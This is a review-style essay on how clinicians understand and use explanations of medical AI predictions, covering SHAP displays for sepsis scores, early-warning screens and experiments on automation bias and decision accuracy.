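The usual criteria for a good clinical explanation come from *What Clinicians Want* by Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), who interviewed ten doctors at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. Six worked in intensive care and four in the emergency department, and half of the ten were still in training. For the interviews, the intensive-care doctors imagined an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about, and the emergency doctors imagined a patient who looked well but had a high risk score.

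The doctors saw an explanation mainly as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which features had driven the prediction, how the patient had changed and how certain the model was. They also wanted to know what information the model lacked, such as parts of the patient's history, and would accept imperfect accuracy if the reasons for it were clear. They liked seeing similar past patients as an aid to diagnosis, but not when time was short.

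From these interviews, Tonekaboni and colleagues derived three criteria:

- Domain-appropriate representation: the explanation suits the task and leaves out what the clinician already knows or cannot use. Age is not worth highlighting if patients of every age would get the same follow-up.
- Potential actionability: the explanation helps with the next step, such as a visit to the bedside, another blood test or a treatment.
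- Consistency: the explanation changes when the prediction changes, and stays the same when only the design of the model changes.

The list omits faithfulness, which can conflict with each of its criteria. If age contributes most to a score, leaving it out makes the display more useful to a doctor but less accurate about the model. The conflict with consistency is deeper. Caraker and colleagues proved that when features are strongly correlated, a full ranking of them cannot be both faithful to each model and unchanged by retraining.

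The interviewers stopped after ten interviews because new ones no longer added anything about explainability. This suggests the list is fairly complete for these doctors, but it may not be for others, since most of these doctors already knew about machine learning in medicine or took part in research on it. The tools were imagined, so none of the doctors was speaking from experience with them. They said accuracy figures would matter mostly at the start, and that their continued use would depend on whether the tool was repeatedly right about their own patients.

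### Reading a bar correctly

Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, tested comprehension directly. The tool is the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2024. Doctors can order it for a patient with a suspected infection. It averages 1,000 decision trees instead of using a neural network, but it displays SHAP values much as the screen for a neural network would.

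Thirty clinicians, half of them nurses, each completed eight assessments based on real patients' data. They interpreted the SHAP values correctly in 235 of the 240 assessments (98%). In all 240, they reported that the values improved their understanding of how the algorithm produced its result, and all 30 preferred the screen with SHAP values to the one without.

These figures show that clinicians can learn to read the values. But in all five assessments where a clinician misread them, the clinician still reported understanding the algorithm better, so feeling that one understands is weak evidence of reading the values correctly. The clinicians unanimously preferred the screen with SHAP values, but the only alternative was a screen without them, and they might have been just as pleased with a list of the patient's most abnormal results. Watson and three of the co-authors declared in an earlier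 paper on the ImmunoScore that they worked for Prenosis, the company that makes it, so an independent test would be valuable.

How well clinicians understand a display depends partly on how much it leaves them to interpret. The FDA's summary of the device, reproduced in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, includes a sample screen for a patient with a score of 92. Under separate headings, the screen lists parameters that increase the risk, starting with a breathing rate of 63 and a systolic pressure of 77, and parameters that decrease it, including a white-cell count of 11.5. Anyone who reads the headings can correctly say that the breathing rate raised the score and the white-cell count lowered it.

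Understanding why the white cell count is in the second list takes more knowledge. The screen marks the count of 11.5 with the same plus sign as the abnormal values in the first list, and a high count usually suggests infection. But these SHAP values are measured against the average score of the patients used in training, all of whom had a blood culture because staff suspected sepsis. A count of 11.5 may be unremarkable in that group, so it could lower the score relative to those patients even if it would raise the score relative to a healthy person. A doctor who read the list correctly could therefore still misunderstand the model by concluding that the count was reassuring.

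According to the summary, a score of 20 also does not mean a 20% chance of sepsis. In the validation study, 23 of the 33 patients (70%) in the highest category, with scores of 87.2 and above, had sepsis. The summary also includes a warning that an abnormal value may contribute little because other features contributed more. The bars can be uncertain too, because the software estimates each SHAP value from 100 random simulations. In a reproducibility test described by Innolitics, the values for temperature were the least stable, but the sample screen lists temperature like any other feature.

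*The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* describes the clinical interpretability of the SHAP values as separately validated. That is fair if it means clinicians can read the values, but not if it means they can predict how the model will behave. Models that respond very differently to a change in lactate can produce the same SHAP bars, so even a perfect result on a test of reading the bars could not show that clinicians can make such predictions.

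Researchers could easily build a harder test. They could show clinicians the bars, ask what the score would be if lactate were normal, and check the answer by running the model on the altered record. To find out whether the display helps clinicians notice errors, they could include patients whose scores turned out to be badly wrong and ask which scores the clinicians distrust.

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, staff who treat heart disease liked SHAP charts, but several could not follow the axis labels and units until an interviewer explained them. "I don't know what a SHAP value is," one said. Another approved of a chart because its top factor matched what they would have guessed at first glance. They were judging whether the chart was plausible, and might have approved equally of a chart of the most abnormal values.

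### A popular display that more people misread

Clinicians can also prefer a display that they understand less well. *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care* (Xian, Mehandjiev and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 206 clinicians recruited through Prolific, an online recruitment service. The three displays explained a decision-tree model that estimates whether an intensive-care patient will soon need a breathing tube. Each showed SHAP values over several hours. The force plot showed which features raised or lowered the estimated risk, the bar chart showed the features' importance over time, and the heatmap combined each recorded value with its SHAP value in a single grid.

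| Display | Preferred by | Comprehension questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | about 55% | 76% |
| Force plot | 30% | 92% |
| Bar chart | 15% | 90% |

Xian and colleagues recommend the heatmap and argue that it is easier to interpret because it fits clinicians' thinking, but their comprehension results suggest otherwise. Participants got about one answer in four wrong with the heatmap, compared with one in twelve with the force plot. A hospital that chose the heatmap for its popularity would have picked the display its staff were most likely to misread. Practice might close some of the gap, because the heatmap contains more information and participants saw it only briefly. The exact percentages need some caution, because the reported overall average of 78% seems too low for the three results it averages.

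Clinicians may have liked the heatmap as much for the recorded values it showed as for the attributions. With the other two displays, they had to connect the patient's trends with the model's attributions themselves. An ordinary trend chart beside the force plot might have given them both without making the display harder to understand, but the survey did not include that combination.

### Attributions, counterfactuals and rules

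*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of explanation for a recurrent network that predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Besides attributions, it tested counterfactual explanations, which describe changes to the record that would change the prediction, and rules, which list conditions that are enough to produce it. Thirty-nine nurses and doctors from two American academic health systems judged five synthetic patients, all at high risk.

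The three types of display differ clearly in the published examples. The attribution display, made with integrated gradients, gives the patient's oxygen supply at 25.8 hours a standardised importance of 4.5. The counterfactual shows that the score would leave the top 5% if the pulse, breathing rate and oxygen supply were lower and the systolic pressure higher. Under the rule, the score will probably stay in the top 5%, whatever the other measurements are, if lactate is above 1.4 at 20.4 hours and, at 25.8 hours, the patient is on extra oxygen with a breathing rate above 20 and a pulse above 92.

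Participants rated their agreement with statements about each explanation from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). They also ranked the five features that best indicated the patient's risk, and could revise the ranking after each explanation.

| Average per explanation | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Increased my trust in the predictions" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
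| "Increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Features whose rank changed | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The statements here are paraphrases. Attributions scored highest on every measure, though no average reached +1 ("I agree somewhat"). When Brown and colleagues asked about each type of explanation in general at the end of the survey, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant.

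The attribution display also had the advantage of showing more features, which gives people more reasons to revise a ranking. It showed the five strongest features plus any others that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule for the same patient, an average of 5.6. The counterfactuals showed 3.8 features on average, and the rules had 3.8 conditions. A revised ranking is also not necessarily a better one. Participants were judging what put the patient at risk, while the explanations described the model, so someone who moved oxygen supply up the list may have noticed something important or merely deferred to the software.

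All the measures of understanding were self-reported. Participants rated the explanations 0.34 points easier to understand for each extra point of trust they already had in machine learning, so the ratings probably reflect attitude as well as comprehension.

The attribution display is easy to misread. The researchers standardised the attributions by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. The results no longer add up to the change from the baseline, and their signs can be misleading. If the average attribution is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.04, a reading that raised the score by 0.01 gets (0.01 − 0.02)/0.04 = −0.25, and a nurse could easily conclude that it had lowered the risk. The researchers did not check for such mistakes in their survey.

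Clinicians rated counterfactuals lower, although counterfactuals show what the model would output for a different record, which attributions cannot show. They are also easy to mistake for treatment advice. The published example could be read as advice to turn down the oxygen.

Tonekaboni and colleagues judged counterfactuals unsuitable for intensive care because they would overload staff who have little time. The newer survey found more support for them. Of the 18 participants who wanted several types of explanation together, 15 included counterfactuals, the same number as included attributions. Brown and colleagues recommend offering several types, but those 18 were fewer than half of the sample, and participants answered the survey away from the pressure of a ward.

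### Conflicting explanations of a correct alert

Two explanations of the same type can also conflict. Rahman and colleagues interviewed 14 intensive-care clinicians and showed them two patient cases, each with two lists of three factors produced by different methods. In one case, only one list included the vital sign that later triggered the alarm. In the other, both lists included it, but at different ranks.

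This mostly did not trouble the participants, for reasons they gave in the interviews. Twelve said that an explanation should prompt a review of the patient and that they would weigh it with everything else they knew, so they would review the patient whichever list they believed. Three pointed out that different explanations can lead to the same decision. Six said that they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and one senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". These numbers include only the people who raised each point, so the others did not necessarily disagree.

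Participants tolerated conflicting lists as long as the prediction was accurate. That makes sense for a correct alert, but nobody at the bedside can check in time whether an alert is correct. Every alert in the study was correct, partly because Rahman and colleagues did not want an imperfect explanation to lead participants to dismiss a correct prediction. The interviews therefore give no evidence about false alerts, where a conflict could matter more. A nurse who found that neither list fitted the patient might rightly discount a false alert, or might be persuaded by whichever list sounded more likely.

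A neonatal doctor preferred one explanation method because "it fits with my ground truth", and 12 of the 14 participants said that agreement with their own thinking increased their trust. Clinicians who choose explanations this way will tend to keep those that confirm what they already believe. However, four participants said a plausible explanation could also challenge their view. Determining which effect is stronger requires experiments on actual decisions rather than interviews.

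### Trends, context and certainty

Clinicians in different studies ask for many of the same things, such as trends and short explanations. Ten of Rahman's participants wanted information they could act on, such as trends in vital signs. The heart-disease staff asked for a clearer view of change over time, along with normal ranges, and the Brisbane nurses and doctors whom Blythe and colleagues interviewed also wanted trends. Seven of Rahman's participants wanted explanations that were simple, short and optional, and 30 of 39 participants in Brown and colleagues' survey preferred a few top features to a full list. Nine of Rahman's participants wanted the patient's history and other illnesses taken into account.

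Designers in a 2025 study of early-warning displays built prototype screens from real patients' eCART scores and interviewed 15 doctors and nurses with at least five years' experience in critical care. After seven interviews, they replaced the separate scores for sepsis, breathing and other problems with a single score for general deterioration.

Participants found the score most useful for deciding whom to see first, and whether it was rising or falling mattered as much as its level. One said that a high but falling score would probably not hold their attention, because patients who were getting worse came first. They liked colours that marked the level of risk, and one suggested greying out laboratory results more than 24 hours old. They did not like "comet graphs", whose tails showed the spread of earlier readings. Some thought that labels such as "moderate" and "high" were enough to describe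 the contributions to the score.

Some participants gave low priority to knowing how the score was produced. One said that a screen explaining how the software arrived at a score of three and a screen that helps to care for the patient are "two very different things." Others misunderstood what a prediction model does. One asked how the software could know what treatment they had given, and another doubted that the score would respond to fluids given a few minutes earlier. A sentence about which data the model receives, and how often, might have cleared up either point, but a ranking of features would not have.

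A hospital could meet most of these requests, including those for trends, normal ranges and the age of a result, with a better feature display and without explaining its neural network. But that would not show clinicians what moved the score, which the Toronto doctors also considered essential to know.

Six of Rahman's participants wanted the display to show how certain a prediction was or whether it might be biased, and one doctor asked for "shades of confidence". A risk score of 30% expresses uncertainty about the patient, but it doesn't show how well the data support that figure. The plausible range might be 27% to 33% for a patient who resembles thousands in the training data, but 10% to 60% for one with an unusual illness and half the laboratory results missing. Both patients would have the same score and could have similar bars on the display.

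Staff want information they can act on, but showing only that can misrepresent the model. A senior nurse in Rahman's study saw little value in length of stay as a factor because everyone knows that long stays bring complications. A participant in the design study objected to age because nobody can change it. Yet length of stay was among the five most influential features in every ward model that Brankovic and colleagues examined. Leaving it out of the display would satisfy such objections but hide one of the main reasons for the score. One compromise is to list the vital signs and laboratory results separately and combine everything else into a single bar, so that the attributions still add up.

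### Differences by role and experience

The setting affects what people want to see. A participant in the design study wanted about three days of trends in intensive care, but a shorter period suits an emergency department, where patients have just arrived. The emergency doctors in Toronto wanted explanations that would help them allocate staff and beds, and valued a list of important features because it could quickly direct them to a particular problem.

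The evidence is mixed on whether nurses and doctors respond differently to explanations. In the survey by Brown and colleagues, doctors rated explanations as more important after working through the cases than before, while nurses' ratings did not change. The researchers suggest that doctors can use an explanation when they diagnose and plan treatment, whereas nurses more often follow protocols that an explanation would not alter, but the survey did not test this. Doctors and nurses did not differ significantly in trust, understanding or changes in ranking, although a sample of 39 could easily miss a modest difference. In the ImmunoScore study, nurses and the other clinicians unanimously preferred the screen with SHAP values.

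Rahman and colleagues conclude that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do, and that the need fades as people get used to a tool. Both ideas are plausible, but the interviews are weak evidence for them. Only two of the 14 participants raised experience as a reason for needing explanations, and the published example is a senior nurse's opinion about junior colleagues. Only three participants were junior. None of the 14 had used AI-based decision support, so they could only predict how familiarity would affect the need for explanations.

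If junior staff do rely more on explanations, they may also be less able to recognise a bad one. A junior doctor in the same study worried that such tools become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams because people trust written data more than someone's intuition. In such a dispute, the person with less standing could point to a chart whose top bar supports their case, and a colleague who doubted it would have no quick way to check whether the chart described the model correctly.

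## Experiments on how explanations change clinical decisions

Clinicians can like a display and read it correctly but still make worse decisions with it. To test how a display affects decisions, researchers give clinicians cases with known answers, include some wrong predictions, and check whether the display helps them use the right predictions and reject the wrong ones. Such experiments are rare for hospital risk scores. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of models for sepsis in intensive care, found 64 studies that reported some form of explanation, but few that showed how it would change what clinicians do. Much of the relevant evidence therefore comes from other clinical tasks.

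### SepsisVision: two screens and one wrong prediction in three

SepsisVision predicts a patient's risk of sepsis. *Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making* (Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero, 2026) tested two ways of explaining its predictions. A static screen summarised the most important features and added a short clinical interpretation. An interactive screen let clinicians question the model in several ways. Six doctors, seven nurses or paramedics and four other health professionals each judged three patients with each screen. Two of the three predictions were right, and the researchers had made the third either a false alarm or a missed case.

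| | Static | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions after seeing the prediction | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Clinicians who resisted the wrong prediction | 65% | 47% |
| Same, with intensive-care experience | 86% | 86% |
| Same, with less experience | 50% | 20% |
| Clinicians who showed automation bias | 24% | 29% |
| Usability rating out of 100 | 85.9 | 71.3 |

Accuracy was similar with the two screens, but the experiment included too few decisions to reliably detect anything but a large difference. Seventeen clinicians made 51 decisions with each screen, of which 37 (72.5%) were correct with the static screen and 38 (74.5%) with the interactive one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 16 points in favour of the static screen to 18 points in favour of the interactive one.

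Clinicians moved towards the prediction whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy rose when it was right and fell when it was wrong. Accuracy fell most, by 40 percentage points, for false alarms on the interactive screen. Clinicians' average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.67 after they saw the prediction on that screen, without a matching gain in accuracy.

The result for experience is striking but depends on a few people. The percentages are consistent with a group of seven clinicians with intensive-care experience and ten with less. Six of the seven resisted the wrong prediction on both screens. Among the other ten, five resisted it on the static screen and two on the interactive one, a difference of three people. Even if only those three behaved differently on the two screens, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance one time in four. Fredriksdotter and colleagues did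 not test the split by experience for significance, and the result is best treated as a reason to run a larger study.

A bigger limitation is that every clinician saw an explanation with every prediction, so the study cannot show whether either explanation is better than none. The drop on wrong predictions might have been as large or larger if the screen had shown only the risk score. The study's firmest results are that the static screen was easier to use, faster and less tiring. These results reasonably support the researchers' recommendation to show something simple by default and offer the interactive features on request.

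### Acceptance, trust, accuracy and appropriate reliance

Studies of explanations report several outcomes that sound alike. Acceptance is how often clinicians go along with the system. Trust is how much they say they believe in it. Accuracy is how often their final decision is right. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Automation bias means failing to override it when it is wrong.

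An invented example shows how these can come apart. A clinician makes 100 yes-or-no decisions, and the model is right in 90 of them.

| | Without the model | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right when the model is right (of 90) | 63 | 72 | 81 |
| Clinician right when the model is wrong (of 10) | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 78% | 83% |
| Agreement with the model | 66% | 76% | 89% |

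Clinicians using Display B are more accurate and accept the model's predictions more often, and they would probably report more trust. But they catch only two of the model's ten errors, when they would have caught seven on their own. A clinician who always followed the model would be even more accurate, at 90%, but would catch none. If only the number of errors mattered, a hospital could drop both the explanation and the clinician. It keeps the clinician partly because the model's errors may repeatedly affect the same kind of patient, and because the harm from one missed case can outweigh the benefit of several correct predictions.

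Averaging accuracy over all cases is even more misleading for early-warning scores, because few of their outputs are alerts. In the Yale data, about 97% of eCARTv5's outputs were right, but 83% of its alerts were wrong. If a new display led staff to treat 50 more false alerts per 10,000 observations as real, their overall accuracy would fall by only half a percentage point.

A risk score of 30% can be correct even if the patient stays well, and a nurse who checks on that patient has relied on the score sensibly. It would be inappropriate for the nurse to find the patient comfortable, with normal readings, and still start an unnecessary treatment because the screen is red. An experiment that records only whether people agreed with the alert would not distinguish between these two responses.

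Many experiments measure how often clinicians accept a system's advice, because researchers can do this without knowing the correct answer. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians experienced in ordering blood products before operations made decisions about a series of written cases before and after seeing a system's advice. They accepted the advice more often when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came with SHAP values or with the result alone. Their trust, satisfaction and usability ratings rose and fell with acceptance. This is good evidence that doctors find clinical language more persuasive than a chart of attributions. But the acceptance rate counts right and wrong orders equally, so the result does not show that clinical explanations lead to better orders.

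In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, the researchers used only correct advice to keep the survey short, and they acknowledge that agreeing with incorrect advice has different implications. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people more likely to follow it also makes them more accurate, including an explanation unrelated to the model.

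### A biased model and a visible clue

In the best-known experiment with wrong predictions, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, using written cases and chest X-rays. They judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, they first assessed two cases unaided, then six with a model's predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with those predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

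Some predictions came from an ordinary model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. The explanation was a heat map over the X-ray that marked the areas that influenced the model's diagnosis. For the biased models, it highlighted areas unrelated to the illness, and the researchers expected clinicians to notice this.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
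| Unaided accuracy | 73% | 73% |
| Change with the ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Change with a biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians mostly didn't notice the model's bias, or didn't act on it. Showing them a heat map explaining the model's output recovered 2.3 of the percentage points of accuracy lost to the biased model (2.2 by the table's rounded figures), which Healthcare Dive reports was not statistically significant. A biased model lowered accuracy about four times as much as an ordinary model raised it when clinicians saw no heat map, and about twice as much when they saw one. Most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed illnesses the patients did not have.

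To use the clue, a clinician had to see that the highlighted area was irrelevant and then conclude that the diagnosis was unreliable. Nearly 67% of participants did not know that a model can be systematically biased, so many may have seen that the area was irrelevant but had no reason to doubt the diagnosis. Training might help, and Jabbour and colleagues suggest that written explanations might work better than images. The experiment does not rule out either possibility.

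An early-warning display would usually give clinicians a weaker clue to a bad prediction than a heat map in the wrong part of an X-ray. Length of stay at the top of a list could mean that the model has learned something odd, or that long stays really do carry risk. If clinicians overlook the misplaced heat map, they seem unlikely to spot a bad prediction from a bar chart in which every item is medically plausible, although this extrapolates from images to measurements.

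Withholding doubtful predictions is an alternative to explaining them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, again on acute respiratory failure. Inaccurate predictions made treatment decisions significantly less accurate, with more unnecessary treatments and more missed ones. When the system withheld those predictions, accuracy partly recovered, but clinicians still undertreated more often than when working alone. The extra undertreatment appeared only among clinicians who were new to AI. Some clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient was fine, which would also be a danger on a ward where staff get used to an alarm for every sick patient.

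### Skin lesions: laypeople, students and doctors

One study compared people with different amounts of training. *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), gives the full design. The researchers asked 623 laypeople to tell melanoma from harmless moles in photographs. Each person judged 12 images, of which the model classified ten correctly. Everyone saw the model's prediction and confidence. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation: a heat map, a set of similar images, or a paragraph written by a language model.

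These are the changes in laypeople's accuracy, in percentage points:

| Shown with the prediction | Model right | Model wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Each explanation with a larger benefit in the "right" column also did more damage in the "wrong" column. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two. If *p* is the share of correct predictions, *g* the gain when the model is right and *d* the loss when it is wrong, the overall change is

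$$\Delta = p\,g - (1-p)\,d.$$

For the written explanation this gives (10/12) × 13.4 − (2/12) × 21.1 = 7.7, as in the table. The explanation looks best because the model was right five times in six. If people reacted in the same way to a less accurate model, the written explanation would stop improving their accuracy if the model was right less than about 61% of the time, and would do worse than the bare prediction below about 58%. The ranking of displays by average accuracy therefore depends on the model's accuracy, and a study that reports only the average can lead readers to choose the display that misleads people most.

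The doctors' results were different. Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, which was to list up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph. Without the prediction, their first choice was right in 11.5% of cases. Seeing the prediction raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong predictions had almost no effect on their accuracy, and Columbia's account describes expertise as a "firewall" against them.

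That reading is too generous, because doctors who are right only 11.5% of the time cannot lose 21 points of accuracy. They might often have followed wrong suggestions, replacing one wrong answer with another. They also did not make full use of the correct suggestions. The model was right in about 79% of cases, but the doctors' first choice with its help was right in only about 33%. Some of them probably entered the model's correct suggestion second or third, since accuracy over all three entries rose by 43.5 points. Still, someone who leaves good advice unused will also look resistant to bad advice, and appropriate reliance requires using the good advice too.

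A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more informative because the difficulty is the same. The students relied on the model more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who were never right when the model was wrong, and found more of them among the students. This measure is crude for such a difficult task. If doctors ignored the model completely and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each image, roughly 70% to 80% of them would still count as deferential after judging two or three wrong predictions.

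Doctors were no more accurate with a written explanation than with the prediction alone. The explanation raised their accuracy by 17.7 points, and the prediction alone raised it by 25.8. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article on the study, Zewe reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. That is true of the averages, but the 8.1-point difference could easily be chance, because its confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better with the explanation. The doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better with the written explanation than with no help, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.08 respectively.

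Half of the participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the prediction, and the others saw the prediction first. Among doctors who saw a written explanation, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher if the prediction came first. Final accuracy did not differ between the two groups. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a view before they see the system's prediction. This would suit a doctor reading a photograph, but an early-warning alert is meant for a patient nobody was worried about, and a nurse can't form an independent opinion first if the alert is the reason for checking the patient.

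### Sepsis treatment: partial agreement with the advice

Some systems recommend treatments instead of estimating risk, and experiments with them show how poorly "accept or reject" describes what clinicians do with advice.

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, built a display around the AI Clinician, a model that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. The model sorts patients into 750 states and chooses one of 25 treatments for each. Twenty-four intensive-care clinicians thought aloud as they used the display to make decisions about real patients' cases.

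With explanations, clinicians found the AI more useful and felt more confident in their own decisions, but they did not follow its recommendations noticeably more often. The researchers sorted the clinicians' behaviour into four patterns. Some ignored the advice throughout, and some accepted part of it in every decision. Others accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. The rest, whom the researchers call negotiators, chose parts of a recommendation to follow, change or postpone. For instance, a doctor might agree to the fluid but wait an hour before starting the vasopressor.

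A doctor who negotiates has neither accepted nor rejected the advice, so acceptance rates are hard to interpret. Accuracy is also hard to define, because nobody knows at the time which dose is best for a particular patient with sepsis, and doctors disagree. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore did not score decisions as right or wrong, so their study cannot show whether the extra confidence was justified.

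Researchers in the United Kingdom avoided this problem by designing recommendations that other doctors would recognise as unsafe. For *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, they tracked where physicians looked while examining a mannequin in a simulated intensive-care unit, with an experimenter playing the nurse, and prescribing fluid and vasopressors for six patients with sepsis. The physicians looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, which suggests that they noticed a problem. But they did not look appreciably more at any of the four types of explanation when the advice was unsafe. In their 2024 summary, the researchers concluded that the explanations did not "rescue" the decision-makers. Physicians' ratings of an explanation's usefulness were also unrelated to how much they looked at it, which is a problem for any study that relies on such ratings.

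In a similar simulation, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the system's suggestion. Doctors given identical information initially prescribed very different doses, so a change towards the advice could be an improvement or a mistake, and the 46% rate does not distinguish between them.

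In the strongest experiment on this question, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first compared a system's sepsis recommendations with the care that 6,928 patients had received. The recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then presented six complex decisions to 228 US critical care physicians, gave them the system's advice in one of three forms, and had a panel of sepsis experts rate their choices.

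Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions. If they had always followed the advice, they would have done so in only 31.8%. The researchers found that physicians often adapted weak advice into something better. Physicians given less prescriptive advice, meant to make them reason for themselves, chose the best treatment significantly less often, in 42.9% of decisions. This conflicts with the common suggestion that less prescriptive advice protects people from overreliance.

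The 31.8% comes from a flattering comparison, however, because nobody proposes that physicians should follow every recommendation. The relevant comparison is with physicians who had no advice, and *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* reports that none of the AI conditions differed significantly from them in these difficult cases. The experiment also varied the form of the advice, so it provides little evidence about whether an attribution display would have changed the outcome.

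### Cues and tests instead of a verdict

Some designers have concluded that a score with an explanation attached is the wrong thing to offer clinicians. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) argue that research has focused too much on whether people accept or reject a recommendation, and has treated explanations as a way to influence that choice. They treat a screen as a set of separate cues, each of which may affect a different part of a clinician's thinking.

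Researchers built eight cues for sepsis treatment, including unusual features of the case, what other clinicians tend to do, and a recommended plan. One prototype lets a physician select a plan, then shows the predicted risk that the patient will need a second-line drug and how often clinicians chose that plan for similar patients. The researchers observed and interviewed six intensive-care teams, then had 25 physicians think aloud as they worked through complex cases.

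Some cues helped physicians resolve contradictory findings, and others made them consider an alternative or settle on a plan. Physicians valued cues that fitted the decision they were making and added to what they already knew. This may explain why studies of explanations have had such mixed results. A doctor who has just counted a patient's breaths learns nothing new from a list that puts fast breathing first, but someone covering 30 patients from another floor could find the same list useful.

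The framework is better at describing how cues influence physicians than at showing whether that influence is beneficial. A cue may lead a physician to consider a worse alternative. In the larger experiment, with 228 physicians, the less prescriptive advice seemed well suited to independent reasoning but led to poorer decisions. That result doesn't refute the framework, because the two studies used different displays, but it does mean that each cue needs to be tested separately against expert-rated decisions.

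SepsisLab applies a similar idea to detecting sepsis. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, began by interviewing five doctors and a nurse who had used the sepsis module in Epic's electronic records. The module alerts staff when a patient's risk score crosses a threshold. The clinicians considered it useless, or even a competitor, because it addresses only the final decision, while their difficulties start much earlier, when they are forming hypotheses and gathering data. A blood culture, for example, takes at least eight hours to give a result.

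SepsisLab displays the current risk, a projection for the next few hours, and a range of uncertainty around both. It also suggests which missing laboratory tests would narrow that range most. In interviews, clinicians often ask for a sense of how certain a prediction is and for something to do next, and these features provide both. The screen still shows feature importance, as one item among several.

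The patient does not always need a test that reduces the model's uncertainty. Suppose the predicted risk is between 20% and 60%, and a lactate result would narrow this to between 35% and 45%. If the doctor would start antibiotics at any risk above 15%, the result would not change that decision, and waiting for it could delay treatment. If the model also uses test orders as a sign of staff concern, ordering the suggested test could raise the risk score before the result came back.

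Six clinicians tried the SepsisLab prototype. They liked it and wanted to use it in their daily work. Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence of a promising form of collaboration, and it is a reasonable basis for continuing the work. However, the evaluation did not compare decisions made with and without the system, so nobody yet knows whether the projections and suggested tests lead to earlier or more accurate diagnoses.

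### When an explanation improved decisions

Explanations sometimes help. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer et al., 2026) reports a preregistered, randomized experiment in which physicians diagnosed radiology cases more accurately when a language model explained its reasoning step by step than when it gave its standard answer without an explanation. The difference was 7.2% (p = 0.040). Accuracy with the step-by-step explanation was also 9.7% higher than with a list of possible diagnoses. The result needs repeating because the step-by-step group had only 23 physicians and the standard group had 24.

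Step-by-step reasoning probably helped because it contains claims about the patient, such as what a shadow on a scan looks like and which disease would produce it. A radiologist can check each claim against the image and find the step that fails. An attribution display with bars of 2 for breathing and 1 for lactate gives a doctor nothing about the patient to check except the recorded values. The written reasoning could help in this way even if it described the language model's actual calculation badly. The laypeople in the skin study could not check the claims they read, and written explanations misled them more than anything else did.

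Saliency maps, which are closer to an early-warning display, have a weaker record. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and it could have come from practice because the surgeons met the three conditions in sequence.

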